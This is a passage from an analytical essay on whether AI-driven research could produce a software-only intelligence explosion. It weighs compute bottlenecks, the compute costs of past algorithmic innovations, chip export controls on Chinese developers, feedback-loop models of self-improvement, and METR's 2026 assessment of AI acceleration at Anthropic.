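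Davidson's argument matters more for the conditions in the table. If doubling A doubles both inputs, it doubles research effort whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 in all three cases. This requires the compute needed for an experiment to fall as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, which isn't guaranteed, because experiments consist largely of training and AI researchers run on inference. The argument also fails if the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, unless the company uses better algorithms to train equally capable models with less compute instead of making its best models more capable.

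Another objection is that companies may not choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its research 1.5 times and doubling its chips only 1.18 times, although the company spends more on chips. If that is right, something other than wages must be limiting hiring, such as the time it takes to train and manage new people. Companies might also buy chips early so they have them when AI can do the research. In either case, their budgets would be a poor guide to σ.

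### Experiments that could measure σ directly

Whitfill and Wu ended their study with a plan for randomised trials. A year later, in the economics paper they wrote with Cunningham and colleagues, they called their estimates "inconclusive" and suggested three ways to improve on them. AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of human labour in these trials would save money. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

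The survey would probably not settle much. With equal weights on the two inputs, the constant-elasticity formula predicts that doubling researchers speeds up progress 1.38 times if σ is 0.7 and 1.46 times if σ is 2. No manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the researchers, the predictions are 3.7 and 30, a difference that would be easy to detect in an experiment. Such an experiment is practical only with AI labour, since no company can hire a hundred times its staff for a trial.

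AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. They also thought AI could get significantly more out of each experiment, and their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that varies both labour and compute, though several groups have built parts of one. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, charges an agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops it when the money runs out. Experimenters can change only the budget, which would measure the value of compute to a given AI researcher. *TasteVal* (2026) holds compute fixed at 40 hours on a single chip. An AI researcher decides which experiments to run and a separate coding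 agent carries them out, so differences in score should mostly reflect the choice of experiments.

Some results bear on whether better thinking can get more out of a small compute budget. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five AI models worked on language-model training problems. Under the standard rules, each model could make three full-size runs. In a variant, it could divide the compute for the first two runs among experiments of any size. This freedom generally made results worse. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of compute and did worse than under the standard rules. Both models are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

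*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that coding agents scored higher in runs where they used more of their compute budget. The rank correlation was 0.55 over 312 runs, with each run compared only with others by the same agent and model. But the agents chose how much compute to use, and an agent may continue because its search is already going well.

METR (2026) measured the combined cost of labour and compute in a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most AI runs. METR attributes part of this to its set-up, which gave the agents continuous access to four H100 machines and probably encouraged wasteful experiments. A version that rationed the machines would come close to the missing trial, at least for small models.

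## What has been discovered with little computing power

Without such a trial, the next best evidence is what researchers have achieved when chips were scarce. Many methods in today's language models date from years when even leading laboratories had little hardware. More recently, Chinese companies have built strong models while the United States has restricted their access to the best chips.

### What past innovations cost

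In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing power behind 36 pretraining innovations that contributed to Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips at once but only briefly.

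The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took among the least computing power of the discoveries listed here. The experiments behind it used about 4 × 10^19 operations in 2017. They ran on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip now commonly used as a unit of computing power. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed could repeat all the experiments in a little over a day. The discovery that took the most computing power, a method for training models to predict several words at once, used almost 10,000 times as many operations.

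Nine of the 36 discoveries took almost no operations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that a faster method gives identical answers, but they may need a lot of hardware to see whether it works at scale. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on computing power. Limiting each project to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them, as would limiting each project to eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips probably would not slow it in rival countries.

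The dates in his table complicate this conclusion. A cap of 10^21 operations also excludes half the list, but it keeps 12 of the 15 innovations from before 2022 and only 6 of the 21 later ones. It excludes all eight from 2024. This cap and the limit of eight H100s exclude different sets of innovations, so applying both would leave only about a third of the list.

The operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. Researchers may have needed less computing than they used, since Barnett expects that people with fewer chips would use them more sparingly. But his totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed a method in large models. These could add a lot, because only a small share of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs.

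If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

Simply counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much individual innovations contributed. The standard estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), was that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the transformer accounting for about a fifth of the gain. Because efficiency gains multiply, that fifth is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

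Gundlach and colleagues began with a tiny transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, which shapes the signals inside the network, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning speed improved efficiency by less than 5 percent. The largest gains from any single component were about twofold.

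The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, the compute needed should have risen to 3.43 times as much, based on the separate measurements, but it rose to only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. The innovations they tested at this size accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

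They found most of the rest by comparing designs at several sizes. Before the transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 26 times as much. Both designs followed a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = *a* × *C*^(−α)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, *C* is training compute, *a* is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain however large the model became. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Because the transformer's loss falls faster with compute, its advantage more than doubles with every tenfold increase.

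The Chinchilla scaling laws are another innovation of this kind. They replaced an earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues, which allocated too much extra compute to larger models and too little to more training data. The team calculates that correcting this mistake yields almost no gain in a training run of 10^20 operations, but a nearly tenfold gain at 2 × 10^23.

At that larger size, the study's frontier size for 2025, the total gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10, leaving a factor of only two or three for everything else. The two yearly rates that Cunningham and colleagues give, 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, also come from this study. Over ten years, the first would multiply efficiency by about 58 and the second by about 9,500.

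These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, then projected the results to a frontier about a million times larger than its biggest runs. One version of the study accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and a revised calculation accounts for a 3,360-fold gain. In the revised version, changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can make the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, since the gap widened from 6 to 26 within the range the team tested.

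### Why a fixed stock of chips would slow measured progress

Suppose a company trains a larger version of the same design, a transformer with mixture of experts, every year. Gundlach and colleagues show that its efficiency compared with an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year, but it would stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. All of that growth comes from larger training runs, since the company has discovered nothing after its first model. If the company stopped getting new chips, the growth would end, and only a new algorithm could raise efficiency again.

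Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the study's figures to estimate what progress would have been with training compute held at 10^18 operations from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would have come from the transformer, so progress on fixed compute would have been much slower in a period without a discovery of that size.

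Even this may understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one estimate of sevenfold at 10^22 operations and another of 20-fold at 10^20, both growing with compute. There is less evidence about improvements made after pretraining, which Gundlach and colleagues left out. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably also works better at scale, partly because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward it. Nobody has measured this gain across a wide range of compute.

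These findings suggest that forecasts of a software-only explosion may be too high if they are based on past progress, though Davidson again thinks the correction is small. Forethought adds that a company whose supply of chips stopped growing would still have far more of them than anyone had in 2017, and might find algorithms that were useless or undetectable at smaller scales. That is possible, but it is a guess, whereas measurements support the slower historical rate.

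Scale also affects whether researchers notice a good method. The transformer was six times as efficient as an LSTM even in very small runs, so a laboratory with little compute could have found it. The Chinchilla correction made almost no visible difference at 10^20 operations, and the paper that established it used about 10^23 by Barnett's estimate, some 2,600 times as much as the transformer paper. A laboratory limited to small runs would probably have missed the error, though the error would also have done it little harm. Small runs can also make a method look better than it is at larger scale. Forethought cites evidence that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but becomes counterproductive when there is enough of it.

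### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have increasingly rented computing power abroad. An analyst quoted by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, estimates that foreign data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this rented capacity would equal about a million H100s at the end of 2026. If both figures are right, the total available to Chinese companies would equal a little over three million H100s. Chips have also been smuggled into China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up there.

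American companies have much more computing power than Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. It estimates that strict enforcement of export controls would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. By 2030 the gap could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how fast China expands its chip production.

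The difference in capability looks much smaller. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (April 2026) cites Stanford's estimate that the two countries' best models were only 2.7 percent apart. A gap in scores doesn't translate directly into time, however, because two models can score almost the same on a test that has become too easy for both.

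Chips could matter a great deal and still produce a lag of about seven months, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose developers in both countries use the same algorithms, and effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, as in the estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Developers with a sixth of the compute would then reach each level of capability eight or nine months late, and those with a twelfth would be 11 or 12 months late. The lag would stay the same as long as the ratio did. The match with Epoch AI's figure may be a coincidence, since national totals are a poor guide to the chips used in any one training run. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

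The usual measure of the lag would also be slow to show a new shortage. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that people usually measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and seldom how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. If Chinese developers were seven months behind and their progress suddenly slowed to half the American rate, then after six months the usual measure would have risen only to ten months. But the time they needed to match the best American model at the start of the slowdown would double immediately, from seven months to 14.

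### What else goes into a Chinese model

The assumption that both countries use the same algorithms is partly true, because developers publish many of their methods. Barnett lists 17 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3, and only five came from DeepSeek. He thinks even this overstates the company's share, since developers tend to cite their own work. The list still shows that DeepSeek invented new methods on restricted chips. Four of the five took more than 8 × 10^22 operations each, so DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with its American rivals.

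Chinese companies have also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude appeared to be distillation attempts, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation, and credited changes to the model's design. A developer that uses distillation benefits from the chips its rival used to train the original model, so its own chips provide only part of the computing power behind the result.

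OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and the effects are difficult to separate from those of the chip shortage. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. A new US rule on rented chips is unlikely to have caused most of the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November, but the same source expected the rule to push the release into 2027.

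Under the new rule, foreign data centres need a US licence to supply Chinese companies with more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power.

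Larger companies have complained in public. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the shortage could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model and that it "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might reduce its long-term target for data centres. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has cut off long conversations and limited daily use for people who don't pay. These limits save inference compute, and they show that a shortage can affect a company's customers as well as its research. The companies have reason to exaggerate the shortage, since they want the rule relaxed or government support for Chinese chips, but DeepSeek's limits on its own users are harder to dismiss as lobbying.

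Some of the shortage is China's own choice. Kok and colleagues cite a report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. But Chinese chips are hard to get. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips. Analysts expect the US rule to slow Chinese developers in the near term and to strengthen China's push for its own chips, which could make the controls less effective later.

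Scarcity can also encourage better design, as Barnett suggests. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, about three to four times as many.

### Inventing a method and using it

All this evidence supports distinguishing the computing power needed to invent a method from that needed to get its full benefit. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s could repeat the published experiments behind the most compute-intensive of DeepSeek's own innovations in about a week. The same chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, the top of Barnett's range for leading models in 2025. Even if failed experiments multiplied the computation needed for the innovation tenfold, it would still be far less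 than that of such a run.

This favours Barnett's view that export controls leave enough hardware for research. The reports from China are mostly about how long it takes to finish and release large models, and a company can fall behind in releases while its researchers keep finding better algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues disagree with Barnett about how valuable those algorithms would be. If the most valuable methods bring larger gains in larger training runs, a developer with few chips gets less from each discovery, and they infer that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. Barnett's count can't show this because it leaves out the size of the gains. The record of Chinese companies doesn't settle the disagreement either, since they train fairly large models and have adopted many methods from better-equipped laboratories.

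None of this evidence comes from a leading developer whose compute had stopped growing, as it would in a software-only explosion. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected the foreign computing power available to Chinese companies to nearly triple during 2027. Moonshot could now become the first leading developer whose compute stops growing. According to 陳, the company has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia computing power in Indonesia, but it has also rented more in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips.

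## A 2026 model of how strong the feedback is

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues derived a formula for how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be to make acceleration self-sustaining, and filled it in with the available data. They roughly estimate that the feedback since early 2025 has been a little over half the required strength and is getting stronger.

### How the loops combine

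Better algorithms affect the pace of further algorithmic progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI models more capable, so the models can do more of the research. Each link in the model has an elasticity. The elasticities multiply along a chain of links, and the results for separate chains add up:

total = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on the pace of improvement)

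Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency directly raises yearly improvement by 0.4 percent, because new ideas build on old ones. The same gain also raises capability by 2 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises yearly improvement by 0.4 percent. The capability gain therefore adds 0.8 percent, for a total of 1.2 percent. If AI were half as useful to researchers, the capability gain would add 0.4 percent, and the total would be 0.8 percent.

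Acceleration sustains itself when the total exceeds 1. Without any new chips or staff, the yearly percentage gain in efficiency keeps rising if the total is 1.2 and falls if it is 0.8.

To connect this to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

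The return to research includes the direct effect, so it is lower when ideas get harder to find faster.

### A threshold of 15 percent and an estimate of 9

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Pretraining efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff at the leading companies have grown by a factor of two to three each year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3, so research effort has also roughly tripled each year. That gives a return of about 1. The calculation works only while progress is fairly steady, as it was in the years the data cover, and would fail if self-improvement changed the pace.

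Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined index of test results. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher, and this relationship has held over many orders of magnitude. If making algorithms more efficient raises the score as much as increasing compute by the same proportion, one extra point requires algorithms that are about a sixth more efficient.

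The remaining number is how much more research a company can do when its models gain a point. There is almost no direct evidence on this, so the economists calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With a return of 1, making algorithms a sixth more efficient takes about a sixth more research effort. Each extra point would have to supply that much effort, which they put at about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

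The paper then compares this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported an uplift of about fourfold, or about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold uplift.

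### How fragile the figures are

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point. Even an accurate figure for engineering would overstate the effect on research, since research also depends on inputs other than labour. But if AI was slowing engineers down in early 2025, as one influential study found, the gain since then is larger than the current uplift suggests. The uplift and the 16 points also refer to different models, because the engineers were describing Mythos Preview and the points are counted up to Opus 4.8.

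An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The gain would still average 9 percent per point, but it would have been 6 percent per point at first and 19 percent at the end, which is above the threshold. The economists expect some increase of this kind. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

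The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that differ widely. If research effort triples each year and capability responds as before, the published estimates give these thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | about 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.8 | about 18% |
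| 3-fold (pretraining, the estimate used) | 1.0 | about 15% |
| 10-fold (whole process of making a model) | 2.1 | about 7% |

A gain of 9 percent per point would be enough under the tenfold estimate but far too little under the estimate for small models. A low figure may be more accurate for a company that has stopped buying chips, since its training runs would no longer grow.

The economists also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort without asking anyone about uplift. If companies spend efficiently, the response equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers (inference), multiplied by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3 per index point. At those values, the loop would reach the 15 percent threshold only if inference took at least half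 of research spending. No company publishes that share, and AI systems now do much more of the research than when the estimates were made, so this method gives a reason for caution about the 9 percent figure but doesn't replace it.

### Where the loop could weaken

Even a feedback loop above the threshold could weaken later if one of its inputs became scarce. Compute for experiments or inference could run short. Human labour could also run short if AI systems wrote code well but chose research directions badly, because people would still have to choose the directions.

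A shortage of training compute or data would weaken the next step, in which better algorithms become a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering and specially made training tasks. Filtering seems to help only once, but AI systems could help design new training tasks. Another source they cite suggests that most algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the same data, which would make data less of a limit.

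More efficient inference can also strengthen the loop, because it allows more AI researchers to run, and they can improve both training and inference. In an appendix, the economists show that this second loop could bring the total above 1 even if the main loop alone did not. The available evidence suggests the second loop is weak. In METR's NanoGPT test, human labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in training speed. The AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's results came from a single run, so they are a weak guide to what a large, well-organised group of agents could do.

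### A spurt followed by a stall

AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others. To show what this does to the loop, Cunningham and colleagues consider two algorithms that are both necessary and whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

*A* is overall efficiency, so 1/*A* is the total compute needed. Suppose each algorithm uses 50 units of compute at first, and AI can improve only the second:

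| Improvement in the second algorithm | Total compute | Overall gain | Effect of a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.00 times | 0.50% |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 times | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 times | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 times | 0.01% |

The last column is the second algorithm's share of total cost. While that share is high, improvements to the second algorithm carry over to overall efficiency, and the loop can be above the threshold. As the share shrinks, the loop weakens, and overall efficiency can never more than double unless AI begins to improve the first algorithm too. The spurt could still have been large if the second algorithm had started with 90 percent of the cost, because efficiency could then have risen almost tenfold before stalling.

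The economists expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. The same pattern could lead AI to advance faster in AI research than in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, so those could accelerate while broader abilities improved more slowly.

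*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a separate model to arrive at a closely related threshold. The model compares the gain from feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In this model too, self-amplification can be strong but brief, because research gets harder as a line of work nears its limits. A new scientific idea can then restart it. Feedback below the threshold can still save a lot of time. In one scenario with invented numbers, it cut the time to reach a very high level of capability from 96 years to 74.

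In the same model, the length of a development cycle limits acceleration. If the ratio of feedback to difficulty is 1.5, a small lead can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, however much compute or staff a company adds. With six-month cycles, that is a little over twofold a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats the time each loop takes as a neglected quantity, and concludes that truly runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

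Burtsev adds that if companies learn enough from one another, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold while each company on its own stays below it. The 9 percent estimate comes from Anthropic's models and staff, so it could leave out this feedback between companies.

### Efficiency against capability

In October 2026 Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI argued that a software-only explosion requires two things to improve fast enough, and that a single measure of AI capability obscures the difference between them. In the model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is the amount of research it does per unit of inference compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and each task gets less compute.

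Tadepalli used mainly the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test to estimate that efficiency had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07, just above the required 1.

The estimate for capability uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes in half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Judging by the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this progress that came from more compute, the return for capability is 3.45.

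Both central estimates therefore meet their conditions, but the efficiency return could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. In the simulations, the efficiency condition held 56 percent of the time and the capability condition 85 percent. Both held in the 49 percent of simulations that ended in an explosion. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates.

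This result is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is currently too weak. Their condition is about the feedback at one point in time, while GovAI's is about what eventually happens if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate. GovAI's condition can therefore hold while people still do too much of the work for progress to speed up.

The main weakness of GovAI's model is that it includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute over chips. Tadepalli acknowledges this, and also that the model never reaches full automation, so it can't describe a company whose research no longer needs people.

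The capability estimate may also be too high because METR's tests consist of well-defined tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the work in between, which is hard to define but essential. METR's tests would miss a bottleneck in that work. But people will have less of this work to do if future AI systems can run a whole project from a loose description.

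### Limits to parallel research

The return of about 1 comes from years in which research effort roughly tripled annually. Automation could make research effort grow much faster, and the same return might not apply then. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, who is also one of Cunningham's co-authors, points out that standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and learn from the results.

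In AI research, some computations have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. This limits how many can work together productively at any moment, and raising that limit itself requires research.

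Trammell calls the means of dividing and combining work "parallelization technology". If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the usual forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology under development, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Buying more chips would not remove that limit, because a chip shortage would not be its cause.

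Trammell also raises two objections to his own argument. Copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly, which could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Each copy could also become a better researcher, which would speed up progress without adding more copies to coordinate. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but considers the length of the delay an open question. To measure it, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing at what size extra agents stop helping.

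### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks these losses are large enough to prevent a rapid takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that AI will become central to building AI, but that friction will reduce each gain, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single score. A model with a lower error rate isn't always more useful. Lambert says that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last few percent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. When he was a doctoral student, there was great excitement about software that automatically searched for better model designs, but it never changed his work.

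Another obstacle is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four, and some can make good use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, since copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. He also doubts that companies will give AI systems unrestricted use of research compute worth billions of dollars, though he considers this less of an obstacle.

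Trammell agrees that today's AI models think too much alike, but he argues that developers should eventually be able to build AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is far easier to alter than a human brain. Some evidence also counts against the idea that research judgement will remain a human strength. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50 percent of the time. This doesn't show that AI can manage a long project with many competing goals, the ability Lambert considers most important.

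### A loop five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that impressive results from AI research agents show sharply diminishing returns, that there is no sign of runaway acceleration, and that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources.

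The 9 percent estimate implies that the loop would need to be about 1.8 times stronger, well below Naam's figure. Much of the difference could come from how much AI is assumed to have raised researchers' productivity. If AI has made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as in METR's survey, the same formula requires a loop about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. His conclusion is therefore reasonable if the survey is more accurate than the reports from Anthropic's engineers.

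But it describes a period in which people still did much of the research. The loop can strengthen quickly as AI takes over the remaining work, so its past average is a poor guide to its future strength. The lack of visible acceleration is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in Burtsev's model a loop that has only just passed the threshold looks like ordinary progress at first. In the same model, fast progress alone doesn't show that a loop has passed the threshold. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

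In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that safety discussions should focus on this question. When he published Naam's post on his blog, he wrote that AI would probably become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Naam's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he maintains his long-held view that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. But he thinks AI is already speeding up AI research dramatically, and his first evidence is an assessment METR made after three months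 inside Anthropic.

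## Anthropic's faster progress in 2025 and 2026

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI is probably the main reason. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the public had until then depended mostly on AI companies for such information.

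### What METR measured

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

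The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate is about 2, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

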